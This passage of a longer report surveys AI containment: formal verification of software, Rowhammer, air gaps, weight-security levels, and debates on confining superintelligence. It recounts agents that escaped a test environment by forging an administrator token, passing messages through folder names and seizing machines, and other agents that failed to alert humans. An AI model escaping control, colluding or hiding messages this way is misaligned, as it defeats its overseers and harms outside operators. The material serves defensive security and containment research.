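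It did find two bugs elsewhere. The code that reads archive files had no proofs, and it crashed on a 156-byte file labelled as containing several exabytes of data. The other bug was in the supporting code that every Lean program runs on. When a program asks for memory, this code adds 24 bytes to the requested size. The largest number it can handle is 2^64 − 1, and adding 24 to that wraps around to 23, like a car's mileage counter passing its maximum. The code therefore set aside 23 bytes for a vastly larger amount of data. Every proof about a Lean program had depended on this code working.

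### From one kernel to 123 libraries

The seL4 operating system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of C code, was for years the best-known verified program. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for every line of the kernel, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total at about 25 person-years, including design and new tools.

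Verifying the seL4 kernel ruled out whole classes of attack. *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) explains that attackers cannot take over the kernel by sending it malformed inputs or injecting their own code. On some chips the guarantee also covers the compiled program, so a faulty compiler can't undermine it. But verifying the kernel's 8,700 lines took 20 person-years. At that rate, NASA's 400,000-line program would have taken about 900 person-years.

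AI has made formal verification feasible for much more software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. The team started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library random inputs to see whether it crashes. They turned each test into a mathematical statement that the compiled program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, for any input under 64 megabytes. Claude wrote a proof of each statement, and a program called Rocq checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work covered 239 tests and took a few weeks.

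The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of fuzzing could try them all. Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). The proofs run to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them. As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, the checker rejects an invalid proof and the AI has to try again. The checker is small enough for people to verify separately, so an AI that writes nonsense wastes computing time but doesn't produce a false guarantee.

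The guarantees are narrower than "123 secure libraries" suggests. They apply only to the tested entry points of each library, running one task at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Most ordinary servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what is probably the first published proof covering a whole Linux program on an x86 chip.

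A bigger limit is that a program can be insecure without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with *logic bugs*, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work, usually without a failure that automatic tools would detect. OpenAI's package store had such a bug. In June, OpenAI's agents sent the store a forged administrator token with an invalid signature, and the store returned a valid one. The store didn't crash, so a proof that its software never crashes could have been correct and the agents would still have become administrators.

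Proofs of stronger properties are also getting less laborious. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, an operating system kernel about three quarters the size of seL4, in 102 days. If both worked on it every day, the proof took a little over half a person-year. They had to plan the proof in detail, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as the finished paper. The proof revealed 11 bugs in xv6.

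| | seL4 | 123 libraries | xv6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | About 20 person-years | A few weeks | 102 days |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines | 1.6 million lines |
| What the proof guarantees | The kernel behaves as its specification requires | No crash on any input under 64 megabytes | No program can corrupt the kernel |
| Some things it leaves out | Secrets leaking through timing | Logic bugs, programs with several threads | Leaks between programs |

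The xv6 result is close to what a sandbox needs, since it holds for any program, including one that an AI writes to break out. But it doesn't guarantee that two programs can't pass information to each other. This is a serious omission for containing agents, because OpenAI's agents organised an attack by leaving messages in folder names.

Choosing the right property to prove may now be harder than proving it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, the hard part becomes stating what the software should do and what to assume about its surroundings. They work for a verification company, but Keles (2026), who is also optimistic about the technique, writes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that it isn't reassuring to hear that a system is "formally verified", because people mean such different things by it. For a sandbox,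 "the agent affects nothing outside" is too strong a property because people want the agent's results, so somebody has to write down exactly which effects are acceptable.

### When the hardware breaks the proof

Ordinary computer memory stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in closely packed rows. If a program reads the same row hundreds of thousands of times in a fraction of a second, it can disturb the neighbouring rows enough to flip some of their bits. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Intel demonstrated this in 2014 on 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. Attacks that use this effect are called *Rowhammer* attacks.

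In 2015 researchers at Google used Rowhammer to give an ordinary program control of a Linux computer. They flipped bits in the tables that record which parts of memory each program may use, until their program could edit those tables. Until then, the program had only read and written memory it was allowed to use, and the attack did not need a bug in the kernel.

A correct proof doesn't protect against Rowhammer, because the attack makes one of the proof's assumptions false. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the hardware must work as modelled, and that the proof's predictions no longer apply if something randomly changes the memory. Chip makers have added protections, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around them.

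People can extend the proof to cover some hardware faults. *LAPSE*, a preprint by Averill, Buzzetti and colleagues (2026), presents a framework for proving that a program still works when the hardware misbehaves, and deals with faults that make the chip skip an instruction. Rowhammer changes stored data instead, so this is only a partial answer. A simpler remedy is to give the AI's code its own physical computer. The AI could still use Rowhammer to take control of that machine, but there would be nothing else on it to steal, and the network controls would be on different hardware.

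### Isolating the machine

The usual way to isolate a computer is to block all its network connections except a few approved ones. OpenAI did this, and its agents got out through an approved connection. Physical separation, or an *air gap*, removes the network cables and radios. Staff then have to carry software and data in by hand, and check whatever they carry out. Some military research sites search employees for memory sticks when they leave.

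Air gaps can fail. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium plant and had probably arrived on a memory stick. But crossing a gap that way depends on a person, which makes it much slower and less certain than exploiting a flaw in a server. The gap must also enclose the computers running the model as well as its sandbox, because the two constantly exchange text and that link would otherwise remain open.

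An air gap suits tests like ExploitGym because staff can load the software for all 898 tasks beforehand. Most commercial agents are more like one that answers customers' emails, which can't work behind an air gap.

When agents need a connection, companies can limit how much data leaves the servers. Suppose a company allows the servers that hold a 2-terabyte model to send out 10 gigabytes a day. Copying the weights out would take 200 days. But 10 gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens of text, at four bytes each, so the limit would hardly affect agents doing research there.

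The limit on outgoing data is harder to set for a company with many customers. If its models send out a trillion tokens (4 terabytes) a day, a thief could hide the weights in half a day's normal traffic. The company would need a separate limit for each group of machines, based on what customers had asked those machines for. These limits would not stop an agent from sending a password, or a short message telling a free model on an outside server what to do.

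### Five levels of protection

In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND lists 38 kinds of attack that could give someone a model's weights and describes five levels of security. Each level should stop a stronger attacker than the one before:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's example of their resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
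| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | 10 people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's ordinary operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

In 2024, RAND thought the fifth level was not yet achievable and that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it. It recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and keeping them encrypted even while the model runs.

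Companies have adopted some of these protections. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it began to limit the data leaving the systems where it stores model weights, and to require two people to approve access to the weights. These measures are meant to stop most criminals. Anthropic did not promise to stop a sophisticated insider or a state that specifically targeted it, so its standard was close to RAND's third level but did not fully meet it. Google DeepMind's safety framework, revised that year, used RAND's scale to recommend stronger protection as its models approached dangerous abilities.

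The budgets in RAND's table need updating because they describe what human attackers could do. GPT-6.2 Astra could cross the Zero Energy network for far less than the $1,000 budget the table gives an amateur. A company that reached the second level in 2024 and has changed nothing since has probably fallen below it. The scale also has no separate category for the company's own agents. A disobedient agent most resembles an insider, because it starts inside the network with real permissions. Insiders are the attackers that Anthropic's 2025 standard covered least well.

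### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI now requires the riskiest model code to run in separate virtual machines. That alone wouldn't have stopped the July attack, because two agents took control of the virtual machines around them. The more important change is to the network, where OpenAI has placed one set of controls at the sandbox and an independent set at the larger group of computers around it. It has tried to ensure that agents can't alter either set. Supporting services like the package store are now restricted too. The riskiest work can no longer reach the internet through them and can use only a controlled service that supplies stored web pages.

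The layers are meant to ensure that no single failure lets an agent out, even one that controls a whole group of machines. This is the right lesson from July, provided the layers don't share a weakness, as they might if the same staff configured both with the same tools. OpenAI is building AI tools to attack its own barriers regularly, because several small changes can make a safe arrangement unsafe.

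OpenAI is also extending its automatic monitoring of agents to all work in which they use tools. Its rule for responding to serious alerts may matter more, because it expects on-call staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, the responders who let the run continue on 27 June would have needed to show that the alert was false.

Taking half an hour to raise the alert and another half hour to decide would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took hours to gain control of Hugging Face's systems. It would be too slow to stop someone from copying the weights over a very fast connection, so OpenAI still needs limits on outgoing data. When OpenAI described the changes, some were unfinished, including a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

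### Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more

The same AI model can help people find flaws to fix or flaws to exploit. Attackers seem to have the advantage, because they need only one flaw. Suppose a program has 40 exploitable flaws, its makers fix 36, and an attacker has a 50% chance of finding each of the remaining four. The attacker then has a 94% chance of finding at least one. If the makers fix 39, the chance is still 50%.

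This calculation is too pessimistic if both sides use similar models, because they tend to find the same flaws. If the makers search first with a model at least as good as the attacker's, they will already have removed most of the flaws the attacker could find. They can also search before releasing the program, with full access to its code. The curl case suggests that this can work. But the makers have to search again whenever a better model appears.

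Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to give defenders this head start by letting selected organisations use Claude Mythos Preview early. The sharp rise in flaws recorded at these organisations suggests that they used the opportunity. But the figures count only the flaws found, and users are not protected until they install the fixes.

A reasonable guess is that such a head start lasts seven months, because downloadable models trailed the best closed ones by roughly that long in AISI's tests. That is plenty of time for a browser that updates itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or a pump controller may go unfixed for years because its maker has closed or its operators are afraid to switch it off. NotPetya spread partly through a flaw that Microsoft had already fixed. Publishing a fix can even make neglected machines less safe, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the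 software to find the flaw.

Proving that software has no flaws could help defenders more than repairing flaws faster. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues for this approach. Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* cites an official at DARPA, the US military's research agency, who thinks AI and formal methods (mathematical techniques for verifying software) could together "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. Both companies sell verification. Verified software would also have to be installed on neglected machines, just as repairs do.

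*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* favours verifying widely used programs of under 200,000 lines of code, with a definite plan for getting people to adopt the verified versions. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* suggests adding verified components at the edge of existing networks. For example, a hospital could put a verified filter in front of a scanner it can't update. The filter would protect the scanner from many attacks over the network, but not from an infected memory stick.

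### Who pays for security

The people who could prevent a breach often don't bear most of its cost. When OpenAI's test environment failed, Hugging Face had to wipe and rebuild one of its main clusters. As an example with invented numbers, suppose better barriers cost a company $2 million a year and remove a 1 in 10 yearly chance of a breach that would cost the company $5 million and everyone else $50 million. The barriers would save the company an average of only $500,000 a year, so it is better off without them, even though they are well worth buying when everyone's losses are counted, because they would save an average of $5.5 million a year in total.

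The strongest objection to the hopeful case is that even when engineers know exactly how to build a secure product, it has to compete with one that is cheaper and arrives sooner. Governments could make companies pay for the harm their breaches do to others, or require certain protections. Both take political effort, and a company racing its rivals to release a better model has an unusually strong reason to put security off.

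Cheaper proofs weaken the objection. If AI cut the cost of the barriers in the example from $2 million to $300,000, the company would buy them for its own benefit. Kleppmann expects verification to become far more common as its price falls, and more necessary because people can't review all the code that AI now writes. Some costs will fall more slowly, because someone still has to decide what to prove and keep the system within the proof's assumptions. For example, seL4's guarantees carry over to a real machine only if engineers also verify the drivers for any device that writes directly to memory. An administrator who finds that inconvenient may skip it, just as many administrators switch off SELinux.

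### What this could close off

For AI systems about as capable as today's, better security could almost entirely close the routes that agents used to get out of test environments in 2026. Those environments are small, and a company can choose every connection. Engineers already know how to build the barriers that would have stopped each break-in. Even in OpenAI's case, the hardest of them, the agents depended on one shared service.

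Copying the weights out is the next easiest thing to prevent, because the files are so large and so few people need them. Existing measures should stop most criminals if companies apply them properly, but they may not stop a determined state. An ordinary sales tool exposed Anthropic in October, and a company with that kind of weakness needs to improve its security before it can promise protection against stronger attackers.

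Hidden deployments inside a company are harder to prevent, because its agents can't be useful without permission to start jobs and change code. Security can still shorten how long such a deployment lasts. Power stations and hospitals will remain exposed even longer, because thousands of separate owners have to secure them.

Formal verification can check the programs around a model but not what the model has learned, so a poisoned model can run on perfectly verified software. Verification also cannot rule out prompt injection, because a proof needs a precise statement of which words an agent reads should count as instructions, and nobody can yet provide one. Companies can reduce the damage by giving each agent fewer permissions, but customers are paying for agents that can do more.

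## Why containment may fail against a superintelligent AI

Barriers that would have stopped the agents of 2026 might do little against a system far more capable than any human. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker thought confinement could only delay such a system, and *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reports a general consensus among researchers that nobody could keep one confined permanently. A few of the arguments for that view assume an AI that can do almost anything, while others already apply to a company running ordinary agents.

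### Talking a guard into it

The staff who guard a contained AI read what it writes, and at least one of them can change its permissions. Eliezer Yudkowsky kept meeting people who could not imagine anything an AI could say that would make them release it once they had resolved to keep it contained. *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes a game he used to test some of them, starting in 2002.

In the AI box game, one person plays an AI in a sealed computer, another plays its gatekeeper, and they type messages to each other for two hours. The gatekeeper must keep talking the whole time and wins by not letting the AI out. According to *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, the AI player may not offer real bribes, make real threats or trick the gatekeeper into releasing it.

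Yudkowsky played the AI. The first gatekeeper gave up $10 by letting it out, and the second gave up $20. People then offered stakes of thousands of dollars. Yudkowsky played three more games, won the first, lost the other two and stopped.

The players agreed never to reveal what they had written, so that nobody could read a transcript and decide that they would have resisted that particular argument. Yudkowsky has said only that there was no special trick. This secrecy makes the games hard to use as evidence. Three wins in five games are also compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. One gatekeeper later wrote that they had been indifferent to the stakes and curious about the methods, and guessed that Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a real reason to win. Yudkowsky's two losses, both in games for more money, fit that guess.

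In other people's games, both the AI and the gatekeeper have won. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports one win as the AI and one as the gatekeeper. The AI player in *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* lost to a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. A commenter on that post pointed out that a real guard could think about the AI's argument overnight and consult other smart people, which the game doesn't allow. At most, the games show that people who feel sure they could resist may be wrong.

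Researchers have since measured AI persuasion directly. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a version of GPT-4 argue with about 2,000 people who each believed a conspiracy theory. Their belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect persisted two months later. Salvi and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when given a few personal details about its opponent in a debate, was more persuasive than a human 64% of the time, excluding ties.

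But the people in these experiments lost nothing by changing their minds, whereas a guard who releases an AI may lose a job or worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticise persuasion tests for this reason in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The nearest real case supports this prediction a little, because the open-source maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressured in the British tests refused to approve its code.

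How a company organises its guards may matter as much as how persuasive the AI is. If an AI has a 50% chance of persuading each of five guards, and they decide independently, it gets out 97% of the time when any one guard can release it, but 3% of the time when all five must agree. Requiring two people to approve access to model weights works like the second arrangement, with two guards instead of five.

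A superintelligent system might find an argument that persuades everyone, in which case five guards would be no better than one. Guards could also fail against an AI without extraordinary ability, since users of Claude Code approved nearly every request without the AI having to argue for it.

### Useful answers

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers considered what it would take to make an AI "leakproof". Its designers would put it in a simulated world where nothing it did could affect ours, and observe it there until they knew whether it was safe. Chalmers concluded that a truly leakproof arrangement was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI is useful only if it has some effect on people, and as soon as they observe it, information leaves the simulation.

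Containment also requires keeping information from getting in. An AI that had read human texts could learn a lot about psychology, then behave in its simulated world in ways that made the people watching want to release it. Even quirks in the design of that world might give it clues about its designers. Chalmers thought a superintelligent system that wanted to leave would almost certainly get out.

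Developers have already given up on keeping information from AI systems, because they train today's models on an enormous amount of human writing. They could still train a specialised system on much less, such as only mathematics, but it would be a very different product.

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined an "Oracle AI", which does nothing except answer questions, in *Thinking inside the box*. They found that even an Oracle AI would be hard to control, though it might be safer than an unrestricted system. The difficulty is that people act on its answers. If engineers ask it for a program to run a power grid and install the program without understanding it, the AI has affected the grid without having access to it.

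*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) mentions a proposal to let the AI answer only yes or no. Each answer carries at most one bit of information, so a thousand answers carry at most 125 bytes, about a line or two of text. This leaves the AI very little room for persuasion. But a single wrong "yes" could still do great harm if the question was whether a new drug is safe.

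A better reply is to ask for answers that people can check without trusting the AI. For example, the AI might produce a mathematical proof, and a small separate program could report only whether it was valid, so nobody would have to read what the AI wrote. The worst the AI could do is withhold proofs or choose which problems to solve. This works well for mathematics and some software, but no program can check an answer about whether to raise interest rates. A company that allowed only checkable answers would also give up most of what its customers pay for.

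### Channels that nobody intended

Computer scientists studied how to use untrusted programs safely long before AI agents existed. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants it to do its job without passing the data to the program's owner.

Lampson described three kinds of leak. The program might store the data somewhere that its owner can read. It might encode a few bits in a legitimate output, such as the amount it bills for its services. Or it might use what Lampson called a *covert channel*, something that nobody meant to carry information. One example is the load that the program puts on the computer, which other programs on the same machine can detect. Even a very faint effect can carry a reliable message if the program sends it slowly enough.

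Total isolation would stop these leaks, but Lampson considered it impractical because programs constantly rely on other programs. A more practical rule is to confine every program that a confined program can call, unless there is good reason to trust it. OpenAI broke this rule in July 2026 because its package store was neither confined nor trustworthy.

The rule is hard to follow. Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Closing the known ones can also take a lot of resources. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that blocking covert channels would slow a computer down unreasonably, while closing the other two kinds would take few resources.

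Lampson's easier alternative was to accept some leakage and limit its rate. At one bit per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 500,000 years to leak out, but a 128-bit encryption key would take about two minutes. The AI therefore can't copy itself to another computer through such a slow channel, but it can leak secrets. Engineers can remove much of this risk by keeping valuable secrets out of the AI's reach. A faint channel is also useless to the AI unless something outside can receive and decode the signal.

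Monitoring can help with channels that engineers have failed to close. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who worked with Lampson at Microsoft, recalls in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that Lampson said a house's alarm, rather than its lock, keeps burglars out. Barak thinks AI companies focus too much on prevention. An attacker who wants a model's help needs only one request to succeed, but has to avoid detection on every attempt.

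A superintelligent system might discover a way for a computer to influence its surroundings that no engineer had considered, and neither barriers nor monitoring would help against an effect that nobody knew about. Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory flips bits in nearby rows, is a modest precedent. But physicists understand electricity, heat and radio very well at the scale of a computer, so an unexpected method would more likely rely on an overlooked use of a known effect than on new physics. Distance and metal shielding weaken most known effects, even when nobody has anticipated how a system might use them.

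Nobody can rule out an unknown channel or estimate how likely one is. Concluding from this that containment is certain to fail has the same weakness as Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's rule that every security system eventually fails.

### A proof from the halting problem

Alfonseca and colleagues claim to prove that nobody could fully contain a superintelligence. Their proof uses the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. If a perfect checker existed, someone could write a program that ran the checker on its own code and then did the opposite of what the checker predicted, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

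Alfonseca and colleagues then argue as follows:

1. Suppose there is a program, *Harm*(*R*, *D*), that always correctly reports whether running program *R* on input *D* would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Write a new program, *HaltHarm*, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation and, if *T* ever finishes, does something harmful.
3. *HaltHarm* harms people if and only if *T* halts.
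4. Running *Harm* on *HaltHarm* would therefore reveal whether *T* halts, for every possible *T* and *I*.
5. Turing proved that no program can do that, so *Harm* cannot exist.

"Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" defines containing a machine as stopping it whenever there is reason to predict harm and letting it run otherwise. The paper assumes that a superintelligence could run any program. Since no procedure can determine for every program whether it will cause harm, the paper concludes that no procedure could contain a superintelligence.

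The proof in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains why. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, whereas engineers need to know whether the particular program in front of them is safe. No procedure can settle every mathematical statement either, yet people have proved Pythagoras' theorem. Similarly, it is easy to see that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops will do nothing else.

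CSER also objects to the assumption that the AI could run any program. It argues that an AI could be very capable without this ability, because the problems people want it to solve are not arbitrary, and that its designers could write it in a way that makes it easier to check. CSER accepts that complex AI systems may still be very hard to predict in practice, and considers this a great potential source of risk.

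The second step of the proof is also limited because *HaltHarm* must be able to carry out some harmful action. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that the AI can do so, but containment is meant to prevent such actions. If a program runs on a computer that can't affect anything outside, people don't have to know whether it will halt or what it would do with more access. Similarly, the xv6 proof can cover programs whose behaviour nobody could predict, because it is about the kernel, not the programs.

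People can also accept a checker that errs on the side of caution, such as one that blocks every action it can't show to be safe. It would block many harmless actions, but the theorem rules out only a checker that is always right. Similarly, anyone can stop a program after an hour, even though no method can always determine whether a program will ever stop by itself.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods could make the error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. They also argue that a superintelligence working on epidemics or climate change would need powerful sensors and information about the whole world, so the restrictions that make verification possible would make it useless. This argument is reasonable for an AI that people have connected to the world, but such an AI is no longer contained in the ordinary sense.

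Checking the AI itself remains difficult. Großmann cites results showing that even simple properties of common kinds of neural network can take an impractical amount of computing to verify, but adds that these are worst cases and don't show that every restricted system is hard to check. The results are still a good reason to put more effort into proving properties of the containment system than of the AI inside it.

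### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures could make an eventual catastrophe worse. They describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because it would help her climb to a height where the fall could kill her.

Their argument about AI has four premises:

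1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (They count an event as a failure if it directly kills at least 10,000 people.)
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached by the first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect things to go worse as a result.

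If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. The argument applies to containment because a company that trusts its barriers may feel free to build a more powerful system behind them.

The argument depends almost entirely on its first premise. Suppose that without barriers, an AI failure is certain and kills 10,000 people, while with them, the first failure would come later and kill 100,000. If that later failure is also certain, the barriers result in 90,000 more deaths. But if they reduce the chance of any failure to 5%, expected deaths fall from 10,000 to 5,000. The barriers would be worth having as long as that chance stayed below 10%. If waiting made the failure a hundred times as bad, the chance would have to stay below 1%, so the argument has some force even for people who doubt the first premise.

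Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety can keep up with the danger from AI. Every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or devices. Causing damage doesn't require the very precise control that near-perfect safety does. Even if AI improves safety as fast as it increases danger, a brief lapse could be enough for disaster. These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. Cappelen and colleagues say that complete confidence in an AI "Armageddon" is unwarranted, because a superintelligence might ignore us.

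The second premise also doesn't apply well to containment. Chalk only helps the climber get higher, but containment limits what an AI can reach, so it can reduce the damage at any given level of power. Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar case, in which handles on the cliff make climbing easier but also give the climber something to grab as she falls. They allow that the handles could be a great idea even if she climbs higher because of them.

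Containment can also let people learn from a failed attempt before anyone dies, because a blocked attack shows developers what their AI will try. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can learn fast enough from repeated failures, but they have no decisive argument against the view that one very bad failure would make people stop. Their doubt and Narayanan's worry about a barrier that fails only after years are both more serious if companies treat a lack of incidents as permission to go faster.

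### Other people's AI

Even perfect containment at one company would not stop another from releasing a similar system. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Yampolskiy's advice never to let an AI out of its box "regardless of circumstances". Chalmers was not sure about this, because someone will probably build an unconfined AI sooner or later, and he thought it better if the first one is benign.

Competition makes restraint harder. When Chalmers discussed the subject at West Point, the US Army's academy, the cadets and staff agreed that the military would not try to prevent human-level AI, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build it first. The same reasoning could discourage a government from imposing strict containment if it believed that this would slow down only its own companies.

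Companies also choose to give AI systems access, for example by connecting an agent to their bank accounts and customer records. Improving the sandbox will not change that decision. This is the most practical objection to relying on containment, and it applies even if the AI is not superintelligent.

The usual proposal for getting every developer to contain its models is a common rule, but that depends on political agreement that may not come. Even without one, containment could help because only a few companies can train the most capable models. Downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones, so good containment at the leading companies could delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities by at least a few months, though the usefulness of that delay would depend on what people did with it.

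### What already applies

Several of these objections would matter even if nobody ever built a superintelligence:

| Objection | What applies to today's systems | What needs much greater ability |
|---|---|---|
| People can let the AI out | Tired or careless staff approve too much | Finding an argument that works on every guard |
| Useful answers affect the world | People run programs they have not read | Hiding harm from experts who check carefully |
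| Hidden channels | Agents misuse services that several of them share | Using a physical effect that no engineer has considered |
| No procedure can predict harm in every program | Perfect checking of arbitrary programs is impossible | Nothing, because the limit is mathematical |
| Delay makes the failure worse | Good barriers can encourage a company to go faster | Causing a failure however good the barriers are |
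| Other developers may not contain their AI | Companies already give agents wide access | Nothing |

People can reduce most of the problems in the middle column with better rules and engineering. Those in the right-hand column are harder, because nobody can test a barrier against abilities that don't exist yet. Supporters of containment mostly answer that it doesn't have to work against a superintelligence, or that it won't be the only safeguard.

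### Holding out near human level

Containment might be needed only for a while. Chalmers thought confining a superintelligent system was hopeless but saw better prospects for confining earlier ones. People could study an early AI in a simulated world, slow the simulation down, and leave the AI in isolation if they didn't like what they saw. Bostrom's list of ways to limit an AI's abilities, which Alfonseca and colleagues reproduce, includes running it on inferior hardware and setting triggers that shut it down if it becomes too dangerous.

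Researchers could use these contained systems to work out how to align or guard the next ones. One participant in a LessWrong debate about AI takeover thought that three years with systems of roughly human ability would make a takeover about three times less likely.

Barak doubts that there will be a separate period in which AI does safety research before companies deploy it widely. AI abilities are uneven, so by the time a system can replace an expert safety researcher, people will already be using AI in places where it could do great harm. Barak also doesn't expect a single insight to solve the problem. He therefore argues that companies should always spend a fixed, large enough share of their computing power on safety rather than wait for an AI scientist to solve it.

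In the LessWrong debate, an opponent of the plan compared it to raising a dragon in a city. However much people learn from the baby dragon, they eventually have to rely on those lessons with an adult that could burn the city down, and they have to be right the first time. Growing the dragon over ten years instead of a day, or raising a hundred dragons with different owners, would not remove this step.

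The reply was that a change of situation doesn't by itself make failure likely. A machine built in America usually works in Australia. The change matters only if it affects what makes the machine work. The respondent accepted that one kind of change is especially dangerous. If an AI is already working against people but waits until it can win, its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

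This suggests testing containment by having an AI try its hardest to escape, with its developers' permission, instead of counting how often it misbehaves unprompted. A barrier that stops determined attempts by one model will probably stop the same attempts by a slightly better one. But it may not stop a model that thinks of attacks its predecessors couldn't, so each increase in ability has to be small enough for the last tests to be a useful guide.

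Developers also have to recognise when a system is no longer near human level. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is superintelligent, for the same mathematical reason that none can decide whether it is harmful. Developers can still test a particular model, but the tests can mislead them. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on descriptions of safety tests later refused harmful requests more often in such tests, which suggests that a model can look safer than it is.

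### Guards with AI of their own

An escaped superintelligence would be much less dangerous in a world full of equally capable systems trying to stop it. Barak argues that humanity could survive an unaligned superintelligence for this reason. If today's North Korea, with its nuclear weapons, had existed 200 years ago, it might have ruled the world. It is now poor and isolated because other countries are much stronger. On this view, the damage an AI can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, so no level of intelligence guarantees catastrophe by itself.

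Barak treats intelligence roughly as an amount of computing power, which people can use for attack, defence or ordinary business. AI makes each unit of that power more effective for attackers and defenders alike. As long as defenders have much more of it, they should be able to keep order as police and armies do now. But Barak thinks we would be doomed if there were only one superintelligence and it wanted to destroy humanity. So even if Barak is right, containment is very important for the first superintelligence, before anyone has another to use against it.

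One commenter on Barak's essay expected superintelligent systems to produce a century's worth of technology in about five years, including many new ways to kill people. Defenders would have to cope with every one of them. Even with a 95% chance of coping with each, they would have only about a 60% chance of coping with ten. Barak replied that attackers do not have an infinite advantage. The commenter agreed, but pointed out that people in 1825 couldn't have built an asteroid defence in a few years, even though one is possible in principle.

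Another commenter doubted that good AI systems would keep bad ones in check, because the most powerful AI could copy itself until it held most of the world's computing power. Different AI systems might also go wrong for the same reason if their developers made the same mistake. The July 2026 intrusion is a small warning, since even the agents that refused to join it did not alert a human. Defence by AI requires systems that will act against other AI systems and, preferably, were trained differently from them.

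Narayanan and Kapoor question whether superintelligence would give an AI so much power. They argue that people's power comes largely from their tools and institutions, which AI can also strengthen, and that better thinking brings limited gains in tasks where chance plays a large part. For example, they don't expect AI to forecast elections much better than teams of trained people with simple tools.

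This is more convincing for politics than for hacking. A hacker can try an attack thousands of times and find out immediately whether it worked, and AI has improved very quickly under those conditions. An AI trying to deceive a government would get slower and less reliable feedback, and its first mistake might expose it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about this difference, an AI could be superhuman at breaking through software barriers long before it was superhuman at persuading guards. It would then make sense for containment to rely partly on people who can physically unplug the AI's connection.
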